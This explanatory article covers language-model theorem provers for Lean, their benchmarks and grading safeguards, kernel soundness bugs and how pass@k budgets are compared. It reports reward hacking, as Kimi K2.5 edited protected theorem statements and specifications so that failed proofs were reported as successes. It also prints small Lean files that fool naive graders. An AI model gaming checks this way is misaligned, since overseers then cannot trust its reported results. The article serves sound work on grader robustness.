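# Comparing automated theorem provers built on language models: benchmarking methods and results

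## What is a language-model theorem prover, and how is one tested?

A language-model theorem prover is a system in which a large language model writes proofs in a formal language and a separate program checks every step. The checker is part of a proof assistant, which is software for stating definitions and theorems so precisely that a machine can trace each inference back to the axioms. Proof assistants are decades older than language models. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists Automath, Isabelle, Mizar and Rocq (formerly Coq) as examples and calls Lean the most popular with mathematicians. Leo de Moura introduced Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and most current benchmarks use its present version, Lean 4.

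Until recently, people wrote formal proofs slowly and by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years by Hales's count. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that an AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

Some systems that do this work are specialised provers, trained or built only to produce formal proofs. Others are general coding agents, which are general-purpose language models that edit files and run tools in a loop, applied here to Lean instead of ordinary software. Anyone choosing between the two will want to know which proves more and what each costs. Interpreting published scores requires some knowledge of how Lean works, how each kind of system uses it and what a system must do to pass the tests.

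### A proof in Lean

Here is a Lean statement that still lacks its proof, simplified from an example in Lean's official tutorial:

```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : q ∧ p := by
  sorry
```

The brackets contain the assumptions: p and q are propositions, hp is a proof of p, and hq is a proof of q. The claim, that q and p both hold, comes after the last colon. The word `by` opens the proof, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for an unwritten proof. The file compiles with a warning. The placeholder uses an axiom called sorryAx, which can prove anything, according to Lean's reference manual, so a theorem that depends on it has not been proved.

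To replace the placeholder, a person or a model writes tactics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe these as small programs that change the proof state, meaning the available hypotheses and the goals still open. A first attempt might use two of them:

```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : q ∧ p := by
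  apply And.intro
  exact hq
```

The tactic `apply And.intro` uses the rule that a proof of "A and B" consists of a proof of A and a proof of B. It splits the goal in two, with q on the left and p on the right. Then `exact hq` closes the left goal. Nothing closes the right one, and Lean rejects the attempt:

```
error: unsolved goals
case right
p q : Prop
hp : p
hq : q
⊢ p
```

After the ⊢ sign stands the goal that remains, and above it everything on hand for proving it. The missing piece, hp, is in the list. One more line finishes the job:

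```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

Lean accepts this version. The three tactics build a proof term, a data structure that holds the whole argument (here, in effect, `fun p q hp hq => ⟨hq, hp⟩`). The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, then checks only this term to confirm that it proves the statement. A faulty tactic can waste time, but the kernel rejects any bad term it builds. The kernel also rejects bad terms that come from a language model's guesses, so a proof it accepts can be trusted even if the model often guesses wrong.

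Longer proofs draw on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics, which Hales says has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. A proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from Mathlib. But the citation must match the theorem's name and form in the installed version, and both Lean and Mathlib change quickly. Even short textbook proofs can fail. mars0i (2024), a user of the Lean community's chat, copied a one-word proof from an introductory book into Lean 4.7.0-rc2, got an "unsolved goals" error, and could not tell whether the book, the software or the set-up was at fault.

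A benchmark problem has the same form as the small example. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample problem from lecture notes on probability. The task is to prove that a finitely additive set function with a certain continuity property is also countably additive. The model receives the problem in English and in Lean, with `sorry` at the end of the Lean version, and must return a replacement for `sorry` that begins with `by`. The benchmark's harness (the set-up that hands out problems, sets limits and grades submissions) allows the model 40 turns. The submission passes if the kernel accepts it.

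### How the systems work

Stepwise provers treat a proof somewhat like a board game in which each tactic is a move. The approach is several years old. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces it through Hypertree Proof Search to AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. AlphaProof's network takes the current proof state and outputs a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how hard the rest of the proof will be. A search program runs those tactics in Lean, records the resulting states, and explores the branches with better estimates more heavily. The search needs only one tactic at each state to lead to a proof, but if that tactic opens several goals, as `apply And.intro` does, the search must prove them all.

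The training signal reflects this. Each tactic costs one point, so short proofs score higher, and where a state splits into independent goals its value G is the minimum over them:

G = min(G₁, …, Gₘ)

The three-tactic proof above therefore has a value of −1 + min(−1, −1) = −2, which reflects the length of its longest branch, whereas a plain sum would give −3. AlphaProof's network first learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. It then trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) on some 80 million formal statements, which another model had translated from about a million ordinary problems. If the search doesn't find a proof, AlphaProof can keep training during the test on millions of variants of that problem.

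Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, also searches over proof states. According to *Aristotle* (2025), it takes a Lean file and tries to fill every `sorry` in it. When a proof splits into several goals, it works first on the one that looks hardest. It may also try to prove a goal's negation, which saves effort on false goals. The search runs inside another loop, in which a language model writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas and states each lemma in Lean. If the theorem is still unproved after the search has tried the lemmas, the model revises the list based on which ones were proved.

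Whole-proof models write a complete proof in one pass, without search or feedback from Lean. One example is Kimina-Prover. In *Kimina-Prover Preview*, Wang, Unsal and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a general model with 72 billion parameters to reason its way to a Lean proof in a set pattern. A single pass takes little compute, so developers usually sample many independent proofs for each problem and count the problem as solved if any of them compiles.

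DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also writes its proofs whole, but its training data took more steps to produce. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, had a general model sketch proofs of hard theorems as chains of intermediate claims, each with `sorry` in place of its proof. A small prover filled the gaps. The researchers joined the pieces into full proofs, attached the general model's reasoning, and trained the final model on the result. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, added an optional step in which the model uses the compiler's errors to correct a failed proof, for up to two rounds.

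Other systems break the theorem up at the time of the test. Hilbert, by Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, pairs a general model (Gemini 2.5, in the main experiments) with a ready-made specialised prover such as Goedel-Prover-V2. It proceeds as follows:

1. The specialised prover makes four direct attempts at the theorem. If Lean accepts one, the work is over.
2. Otherwise the general model looks up relevant theorems in Mathlib, writes an informal proof and turns it into a Lean sketch, in which each intermediate claim carries a `sorry`. Lean checks that the sketch holds together.
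3. The general model restates every claim as a separate theorem, and the specialised prover makes four attempts at each.
4. For a claim that survives those attempts, the general model judges whether it is true and properly stated. A bad claim sends the system back to step 2. If the claim is sound, the general model tries to write a short proof itself, correcting it against Lean's errors.
5. Any claim still open goes through step 2 as a theorem in its own right, and so on down to a fixed depth. The system then joins the finished parts into one proof.

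ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) follows a similar plan, with a model tuned for each job. A natural-language prover writes the argument in mathematical prose, and a sketch model converts it into lemmas in Lean. A Lean prover, which can also search Mathlib and run Python, then tries to prove or disprove each lemma, and keeps the lemmas Lean has accepted to avoid rewriting them. If the Lean prover disproves a lemma, the sketch model repairs the sketch. If the Lean prover can neither prove nor disprove a lemma, that lemma gets its own sketch. In training, the sketch model received a reward only when Lean could process its sketch, the sketch had at least three lemmas and no false ones, and a language-model judge rated it 0.7 or better.

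General coding agents can be used to write Lean proofs without any special training by the user. A 2025 post from the formal-methods company Galois, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, describes the basic routine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes a proof, runs Lean's build command, reads the errors, edits the file and builds again. Halfway through the project, the writer installed a Lean server that let the agent query the open goals, search the code and run snippets, and he found the agent noticeably better at proving. He had first tried a few specialised models and got little help from them, by his account because they were made to prove single theorems. Much of his work was choosing definitions, splitting up large claims and rebuilding the theory when an early choice went wrong. He did not test those models systematically, so his experience is weak evidence about their strength,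 but it shows that the two kinds of system are meant for different work.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, built a fuller scaffold, the program around a model that supplies tools, memory and feedback. Their scaffold gives Claude Code a Lean server, a semantic search over Mathlib and other libraries, and a way to consult other language models when it is stuck. Another tool produces informal proofs. One copy of Gemini writes a solution and another checks it, for up to 20 rounds, and the solution is accepted only if it passes three separate checks. The agent decides when to call each tool. The researchers chose this design partly because a better base model improves the whole system without retraining. The drawback, as Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lea*, is that a general harness must be set up as a Lean workspace before any mathematics begins. Their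 own agent comes with the Lean tools already connected.

Symbolic tactics need no language model. Aesop (Limperg and From, 2023), cited in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024), runs a best-first search, which always expands the most promising open goal next. The newer `grind` is part of Lean's support for SMT solving, which automatically handles queries in a restricted logic. A writer at Galois found such automation very useful within a limited range of problems. These tactics are a natural baseline for comparisons, since solving a problem that one of them can close alone is little evidence of a language model's ability.

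These families overlap. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) sort provers into tree search and whole-proof generation, and put Hilbert and Seed-Prover 1.5 in the whole-proof group. ByteDance's team places Seed-Prover 1.5 in neither group because it interacts with Lean lemma by lemma. Aristotle both searches over states and revises lemmas. A system's label in a results table therefore doesn't reliably show how often it called Lean. Requena and colleagues found that repeated revision in response to Lean's errors contributed most to their own agent's performance.

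### What the benchmarks demand

The tests fall into five kinds by the task they set.

| Task | Example | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a competition problem | miniF2F | School-level contest problems, up to the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| | PutnamBench | Problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition |
| Prove a textbook or graduate theorem | ProofNet | Undergraduate mathematics |
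| | FATE | Abstract and commutative algebra at three levels, the top one at or beyond PhD qualifying exams |
| | LeanCat | Category theory |
| Fill a gap in a real library | SorryDB | Unfinished proofs from public Lean projects |
| Build missing theory | A research paper as a Lean project | New definitions and lemmas, as well as the final theorem |
| Prove a program correct | A program with its specification | A formal statement of what the program must do, and the task of proving that it does |

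These tasks require different abilities. A competition problem tends to need a clever argument using elementary concepts, while a graduate theorem may follow quickly once the prover finds the right lemma in Mathlib. ByteDance's team found that its Seed-Prover 1.5 made about ten library searches per attempt on the middle level of FATE, compared with one or two on Putnam problems.

An agent that builds theory has to do more than prove a given statement. Liu and colleagues used their agent, together with two human experts, to formalise a paper on Brascamp–Lieb inequalities in more than 8,000 lines, and the agent introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems on its own. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) went further in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, which tackled an open problem in commutative algebra. One of their agents found a proof in ordinary mathematical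 language and another turned it into a complete Lean project, with essentially no human help. In projects like these, a reader still has to check that the main statement and the definitions it relies on mean what they should. A competition benchmark is meant to settle this before the prover starts.

### A grader without opinions

Formal proof seems an ideal test of mathematical ability because grading it requires no subjective judgment. A proof in English can skip a case or cite a lemma that does not exist, and Ravi and colleagues note that even expert reviewers may overlook such errors. The kernel rejects an invalid proof, however plausible it looks. It also needs no model answer, so it accepts any valid proof, including one that nobody foresaw, and a benchmark can contain problems that no human has solved. Checking a proof takes little enough compute to be done millions of times, which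 is why so many of the systems above use the result as their training reward.

But the kernel's verdict concerns one proof of one statement. Ranking two systems takes a good deal more, and four things make it hard.

A test of a prover must define what counts as a proof. According to Lean's manual, the editor marks a theorem as successful even when it relies on another theorem that contains `sorry`. The manual groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones and recommends checking them with Comparator, a sandboxed judge that compares a submission with a trusted copy of the statement. Benchmarks also set their own rules. Ravi and colleagues reject any attempt containing the words `axiom` or `local instance`, and Requena and colleagues add a language model as a second reviewer.

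Tests also differ in how many resources they allow a prover. The usual measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, but what counts as one attempt varies widely. For Lin and colleagues, without refinement rounds, it is one text of at most 30,000 tokens (word fragments). For Seed-Prover 1.5, it may include 28 tool calls. Liu and colleagues let their agent spend about $50 on an ordinary problem and about $1,000 on the hardest. AlphaProof's extra training during a test took hundreds of chip-days per problem.

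The Lean statement of a benchmark problem may not match the English original. ByteDance's team found so many such faults in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, that it lists its score there only for reference. A benchmark's size can also vary between versions. Lin and colleagues used a version of PutnamBench with 644 problems, Ren and colleagues used one with 658, and Seed-Prover 1.5 was tested on one with 660. Public problems may also appear, with their solutions, in training data or search results, so Ravi and colleagues keep their collection private.

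The tools available to provers also differ. Requena and colleagues let their agent search the web, while Liu and colleagues turned web search off. Tests also use different versions of Lean, and therefore of its library, Mathlib. Lin and colleagues used Lean 4.9, Varambally and colleagues 4.15, ByteDance's team 4.22, and Ravi and colleagues 4.25. Some problems in FormalProofBench have solutions that depend on a theorem only recently added to Mathlib, which a prover running on an older version would have to prove first.

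## When does a submitted proof count as a proof?

No valid proof of 2 + 2 = 5 exists, so a grader that accepts a supposed proof of it is flawed. Several short Lean files can still pass as such a proof, each using a different trick. Benchmarks have to guard against all of these tricks, because training a prover on the grader's verdicts rewards a trick as much as a real proof.

### Five checks

The most basic check is whether the file compiles. Since a file with `sorry` in place of a proof compiles too, a grader must also confirm that no `sorry` remains, and no `admit`, which is another way of writing it. This file contains neither:

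```lean
theorem wrong (h : 2 + 2 = 5) : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  exact h
```

Lean is right to accept this, because the prover has added the conclusion to the assumptions and the theorem is now only that 2 + 2 = 5 if 2 + 2 = 5. A third check compares the submitted statement with the original, and it must cover definitions as well as wording. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, gives the example of `IsGreatest`, Mathlib's term for an element that belongs to a set and is at least as large as everything else in it. If a submission redefines `IsGreatest` to mean only that the element belongs to the set, the theorem's wording is unchanged, but the prover no longer has to show that the element is the largest.

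A prover can also leave the statement alone and assume whatever it needs:

```lean
axiom trick : ∀ r : Prop, r

theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  exact trick (2 + 2 = 5)
```

The new axiom declares every proposition true. The fourth check uses Lean's command `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms behind a theorem, including any that enter through a lemma. For this file the list contains `trick`. It would contain `sorryAx` if the proof, or any lemma behind it, used `sorry`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms:

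- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: elements that a relation groups together become equal in the quotient.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any non-empty type.

A strict grader permits only these three axioms, but the ones a given theorem uses can change between Lean versions. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, one unchanged theorem uses two of them under Lean 4.35 and all three under Lean 4.36, because the newer version finds a different proof of a fact the theorem relies on.

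All four checks rely on Lean's own report on the file, and a submission can interfere with that report. A Lean file can define new tactics, which Lean runs in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious tactic can add a theorem that the kernel never checked or tamper with memory. The fifth check is to export the finished proof and recheck it with a kernel outside the process that produced it. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found a kernel bug that a program could exploit only from inside that process. According to Lean's release notes, the bug did not affect proofs rechecked with Comparator.

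*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous writer Sonny, tries such checks on seven tiny files that all compile. One contains a genuine proof, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one states that 1 is prime. `#print axioms` exposed two of the six false ones, and a recheck exposed a third. The other three relied on altered definitions or types and passed every kernel check, including one by a second kernel. Sonny caught them by reading the statements and definitions. A grader with trusted copies of both can automatically compare a submission against them.

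### Comparator and SafeVerify

Comparator works this way. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built it so that a series of AI mathematics competitions could grade language models' proofs reliably. Whoever runs the test supplies a trusted file called Challenge, which states the theorems with `sorry` in place of their proofs, and a list of permitted axioms. The prover supplies a file called Solution, with the same theorems and real proofs. As the documentation of Lean's *Comparator* describes it, the tool then takes these steps:

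1. It builds Challenge in a sandbox, which restricts where code in the file can write, and exports the result.
2. It does the same with Solution.
3. It compares the theorem statements in the two exports, along with every definition they use.
4. It checks that the proofs in Solution use only the permitted axioms.
5. It feeds the exported Solution to the Lean kernel. If the user asks for it, nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, goes over the proof as well.

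The `IsGreatest` trick fails at step 3 because the two definitions differ. The exports matter because Lean normally loads compiled files straight into memory, where a sophisticated attacker could plant something harmful.

The guarantee holds only if Challenge and everything it imports are trustworthy and the sandbox is secure. It also requires that nobody has compiled Solution on the same machine beforehand, because code in Solution could have altered Challenge. The Lean kernel must be correct too, or, if nanoda is switched on, at least one of the two kernels must be.

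SafeVerify, a tool from the Lean community, also checks untrusted proofs, but it has proved easier to fool than Comparator. In January 2026 a user of the Lean community's chat built a natural number that violates Lean's own format for numbers, passed it directly to the kernel, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. `#print axioms` listed only `propext`. The file got past SafeVerify and an older tool, lean4checker, and the user thought someone could in principle have used it to claim cash bounties for proofs. It did not get past Comparator, which exports the submission as text before checking it. One exploit isn't enough to judge how the two tools compare today, but it shows that the export can block an attack that the other tools missed. Lean's own leaderboard for AI formalisation, lean-eval, uses Comparator for grading.

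### When the grading rule changes the score

Even a prover that exploits no loopholes can gain or lose points depending on what the benchmark accepts as a proof. Lean can settle some claims by calculation, for instance that a particular number is prime. The tactic `decide` has the kernel carry out the calculation. The tactic `native_decide` compiles it to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer. This is usually much faster, but the proof depends on the compiler as well as the kernel. `#print axioms` shows this dependence by listing `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`.

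Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a leaderboard of 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level, first rejected proofs that used `native_decide` and later accepted them. The instructions had forbidden new axioms, but `native_decide` introduces none, because the axioms it uses come with Lean. Vals AI concluded that its grader had enforced a rule missing from the instructions. The change affected seven models, each on one of two problems. Each problem is worth one percentage point, which matters because the top eight entries were within a point of each other in late October 2026.

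Both rulings are defensible. The first counts only what the kernel has checked, while the second holds models to the instructions they received. Lwin's verifier would reject the same proof because it does not allow `native_decide`. A practical reason for the stricter rule is that the code around the kernel has faults of its own. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how an error in a low-level string function, not in the kernel, led Lean 4.33.1 to display check marks beside a nonsensical proof.

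Axiom rules make a larger difference on software projects. Lwin ran Claude Code with the model Opus 5 on 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a benchmark of proofs taken from real repositories. The same run counts as 100 solved tasks under the benchmark's rules and 89 under the strict axiom policy. The agent may not have cheated on the other 11, because some lemmas in the repositories already depend on `sorryAx` or on compiled code, and any proof that cites them inherits the dependence.

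Agents that edit whole files can also break the rules. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of verified programs, by running three agents on it. In early runs, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file that it was supposed to leave alone. It added a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove, as in the first example above, or rewrote a fixed specification. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. Kimi also deleted the tags that mark the sections of the file, which hurt its score because the benchmark treats a section without tags as `sorry`.

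The researchers responded by adding a compliance check before Kimi reported its result:

- Every section tag must still be present. If one is missing, the harness asks the agent to restore it.
- The fixed text must be unchanged, with no added axiom and no redeclared signature. If the agent has altered it, the harness puts the original back.
- The final report must consist of exactly one of the permitted status labels.

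After a violation, the agent received an explanation and continued, with up to three retries per check. When the retries ran out, the harness recorded a failure. This corrected Kimi's score, but Kimi therefore followed a slightly different procedure from the other two agents, which ran without the check.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

All these checks end with a kernel accepting or rejecting the proof, and in July 2026 the Lean kernel accepted a false one. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry`. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. De Moura (2026) reports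 in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

The fault concerned inductive types, which Lean defines by listing constructors, the ways to build their members. One such type can appear inside another, as in a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel handles these cases by generating an auxiliary type. If none of the constructors mentioned a parameter, it disappeared from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could use a meaningless expression as that parameter and derive a contradiction.

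Rechecking in a separate process did not help, because the bad definition survived the export. Lean's release notes confirm that the exploit worked even through Comparator. Kumar's file also passed a version of nanoda from the week before, because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda did check the neglected parameter, but the file had put an expression there that this version wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

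De Moura distinguishes the kernel's code from the theory behind Lean and attributes the bug entirely to the code. Hales, assessing Lean's reliability for mathematicians, starts with the theory and cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed that standard set theory can be translated into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and that a version of that type theory can be translated into set theory with some additional large-number axioms. Mathematicians who trust set theory therefore have some reason to trust type theory, but the result does not cover mistakes in the program that implements it.

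The bug posed little risk to ordinary proofs. Exploiting it required a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel, because Lean's normal front end would have rejected the bad expression. A model writing standard tactics would not have triggered it by accident. But if a grader relied on a single kernel or an outdated second kernel, the bug did undermine confidence in submissions from any person or system with a reason to cheat.

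Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel and store bulky proof objects, partly so that a second program can check them. He thought storing these objects was a heavy burden for a backup that would also fail when needed. He knew of no case in which a second checker had detected an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

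Later bugs provide some evidence on the value of a second checker. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for other mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of the first batch. More bugs followed in August. The table combines information from Lean's July and August release notes.

| Fault in the official kernel | Fixed in | What nanoda did |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters in nested types | 4.32.2 (July 28) | Did not share the fault, but an old version accepted Kumar's file |
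| Equality checks that depended on earlier queries | 4.33.1 (August 21) | Rejected both exploits |
| Faulty test of whether a term is a proposition | 4.33.1 | Accepted the false proof |
| Memory corruption when a counter overflowed | 4.33.1 | Was not affected |

A second kernel therefore stops many exploits, but two kernels can share a mistake. A narrower form of Paulson's objection still holds, because researchers found these bugs by looking for them, not because nanoda and Lean gave different verdicts on a published proof.

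Lean's developers have since added more kernels. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that, from version 4.35.0, a single command can recheck a project with the official kernel and four others. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, in Lean under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. Claude also proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out programming mistakes in the checker as long as set theory is consistent. The compiler and runtime could still contain errors, so Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, but de Moura says that the current approach to external checking does not scale to projects the size of the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

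### Testing the checkers

A grader can compare the many available kernels using Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite that runs each one on valid and invalid proofs. It ranks kernels first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and finally by their speed on Mathlib. A kernel can decline a test that uses a feature it doesn't support, with little effect on its rank.

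One of the invalid proofs, in the Arena's test "nat-rec-rules", exploits the rule Lean uses to compute by recursion on the natural numbers. The test supplies a false rule that always returns the result for zero. A correct kernel derives the rule independently and detects the mismatch, but a faulty one might compare the supplied rule with itself, find a match, and accept a proof of `False`.

In late November 2026 the official kernel and Nanoda both rejected all 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel accepted all 150 valid ones, and Nanoda accepted 148. The lowest-ranked entry, written in Fortran, accepted six invalid proofs. These results test only for mistakes that somebody has already thought of. The Collatz exploit, for example, entered the suite only after the official kernel had accepted it. The suite grows as people find new bugs, and an Arena snapshot from June had only 49 invalid proofs.

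### What "checked in Lean" leaves open

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct, but is strong evidence once somebody has made four checks, even given the kernel bug and the tendency of AI systems to exploit their reward. The checks are that the Lean statement matches the informal one, the code compiles, it uses only the stated axioms, and a second kernel accepts the proof. Artificial Wasteland lists these checks and applies them to its own files.

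Software can answer the last three questions, given a large enough computer. The Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its writer could vouch for the proof only after Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The first question requires a reader. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena Project counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

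Some wrong statements do little harm to a benchmark's credibility. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no prover can prove it without cheating. The prover loses a point it might have deserved, but its failure isn't counted as a success.

A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built an example from Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a condition on a difference of this kind, which the primes 3 and 3 satisfied for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks on the online version of Comparator accepted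 the proof, which is valid for the statement as written.

Comparator has a similar blind spot when a problem asks the prover to supply a definition as well as a proof. Lean's documentation gives this example:

```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The intended answer is `True` or `False`, with a proof. But a system could define `ChallengeSolution` as `RiemannHypothesis` and prove in one step that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The names, types and axioms would all be acceptable, so the documentation requires an additional reviewer, possibly human, for every problem of this type.

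Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that translation can also change a proof. When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it succeeds if Lean accepts the result, even if the argument has changed. They contend that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch matters less for most benchmarks, which fix the formal statement and accept any valid proof of it. But benchmark writers also translate from English when they write the statement. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. Their result concerns all possible texts and does not predict how often an expert will misread a contest problem.

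A formal statement is harder to check when it depends on more definitions. A Lean expert can spot a missing condition in a two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced that its system had proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. When the Xena post appeared, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considered the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement was right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. A kernel can confirm that the proof follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions describe the intended groups.

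## How can scores be compared when systems spend different amounts?

Scores can be hard to compare even when two tests use the same standard for what counts as a proof. A prover with a thousand attempts at each problem will usually solve more than the same prover with one, so a score means little unless the budget is reported with it. Pass@k does this by including the number of attempts allowed, k. It works well when the attempts are alike, but one system's attempt can use thousands of times more compute than another's.

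### How pass@k works

The simplest way to measure pass@8 is to make eight attempts at each problem and check whether any succeeded, but the answer then depends heavily on luck. A steadier method is to make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the successes, c. One can then calculate how often a random choice of k attempts from those n would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

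Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are failures. A benchmark's score is the average of this figure over its problems.

Suppose a prover makes 64 attempts at a problem and four succeed. The estimated pass@8 is 1 − C(60, 8) / C(64, 8), or about 0.42. Using the observed success rate of 1 in 16 to calculate 1 − (15/16)⁸ gives about 0.40. This second method gives slightly low estimates on average, while the first is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true value over many repetitions. When k equals n, the first formula can return only 0 or 1 for each problem, so the benefit of extra attempts is lost.

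A single batch of n attempts per problem yields a pass@k score for every k up to n, and the ranking of systems can change with k. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports scores at seven values of k, based on 64 attempts per problem on its algebra benchmark. On the easiest level, Kimina-Prover scores 10.5% with one attempt and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 8.0%. With 16 attempts they are level at about 28%, and with 64 Gemini leads by 40.0% to 36.0%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and OpenAI's o3 are within a point of each other with one attempt and 11 points apart with 64. Extra attempts help most when a system's successes are spread over many problems that it solves only occasionally.

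### What counts as one attempt

In the FATE tests, an attempt is one complete proof of at most 64,000 tokens, written without feedback from Lean. The 64 attempts are independent, as the formula requires.

Other systems revise their proofs. *OProver* (2026) describes a prover that, after each failed attempt, reads Lean's errors, looks up similar verified proofs and tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of rounds. Its reported Pass@32 presumably counts 32 such runs, so it could include several times as many proof attempts as a Pass@32 without revision.

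*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Goedel-Prover-V2 generates an average of about 18,400 tokens for a first proof, 21,600 for the first correction and 23,800 for the second. An attempt that uses both corrections therefore generates about three and a half times as much text as one that uses neither. In the paper's table of PutnamBench results, Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 43 problems at pass@32 without corrections and 57 with them.

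A third meaning appears in *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 unproved statements in applied mathematics. One appendix describes Pass@32 as the chance that a single chain of repairs succeeds within 32 turns, although another passage calls the attempts independent. In a chain of repairs, each attempt depends on the ones before it, so the formula for random choices does not apply. An early mistake can also spoil the whole chain, which can't happen when each attempt starts afresh.

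When the system is an agent, a pass@1 score can cover a lot of work. Requena and colleagues use this label for one run of their agent, AxProverBase, which may revise its proof up to 50 times. The label is reasonable, since a user who starts the agent once gets one result. But pass@1 counts only runs, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about the work done in each.

### The PutnamBench leaderboard

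PutnamBench's public leaderboard has a column for budgets. Requena and colleagues reproduce the Lean section as it stood in January 2026, when the benchmark had 672 problems. The selection below includes AlephProver, a commercial agent from Logical Intelligence; Ax-Prover, a forerunner of AxProverBase; and InternLM2.5-StepProver, which searches for proofs step by step.

| System | Problems solved | Budget as listed |
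|---|---|---|
| AlephProver | 668 | $68 on average, with a limit of $1,400 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 H20 GPU-days per problem |
| Hilbert | 462 | average pass@1840 |
| Ax-Prover | 91 | pass@1, about 100 tool calls on average |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | pass@184 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | pass@1024 |
| GPT-5 in a simple agent loop | 28 | pass@1, 10 tool calls |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 6 | pass@2×32×600 |

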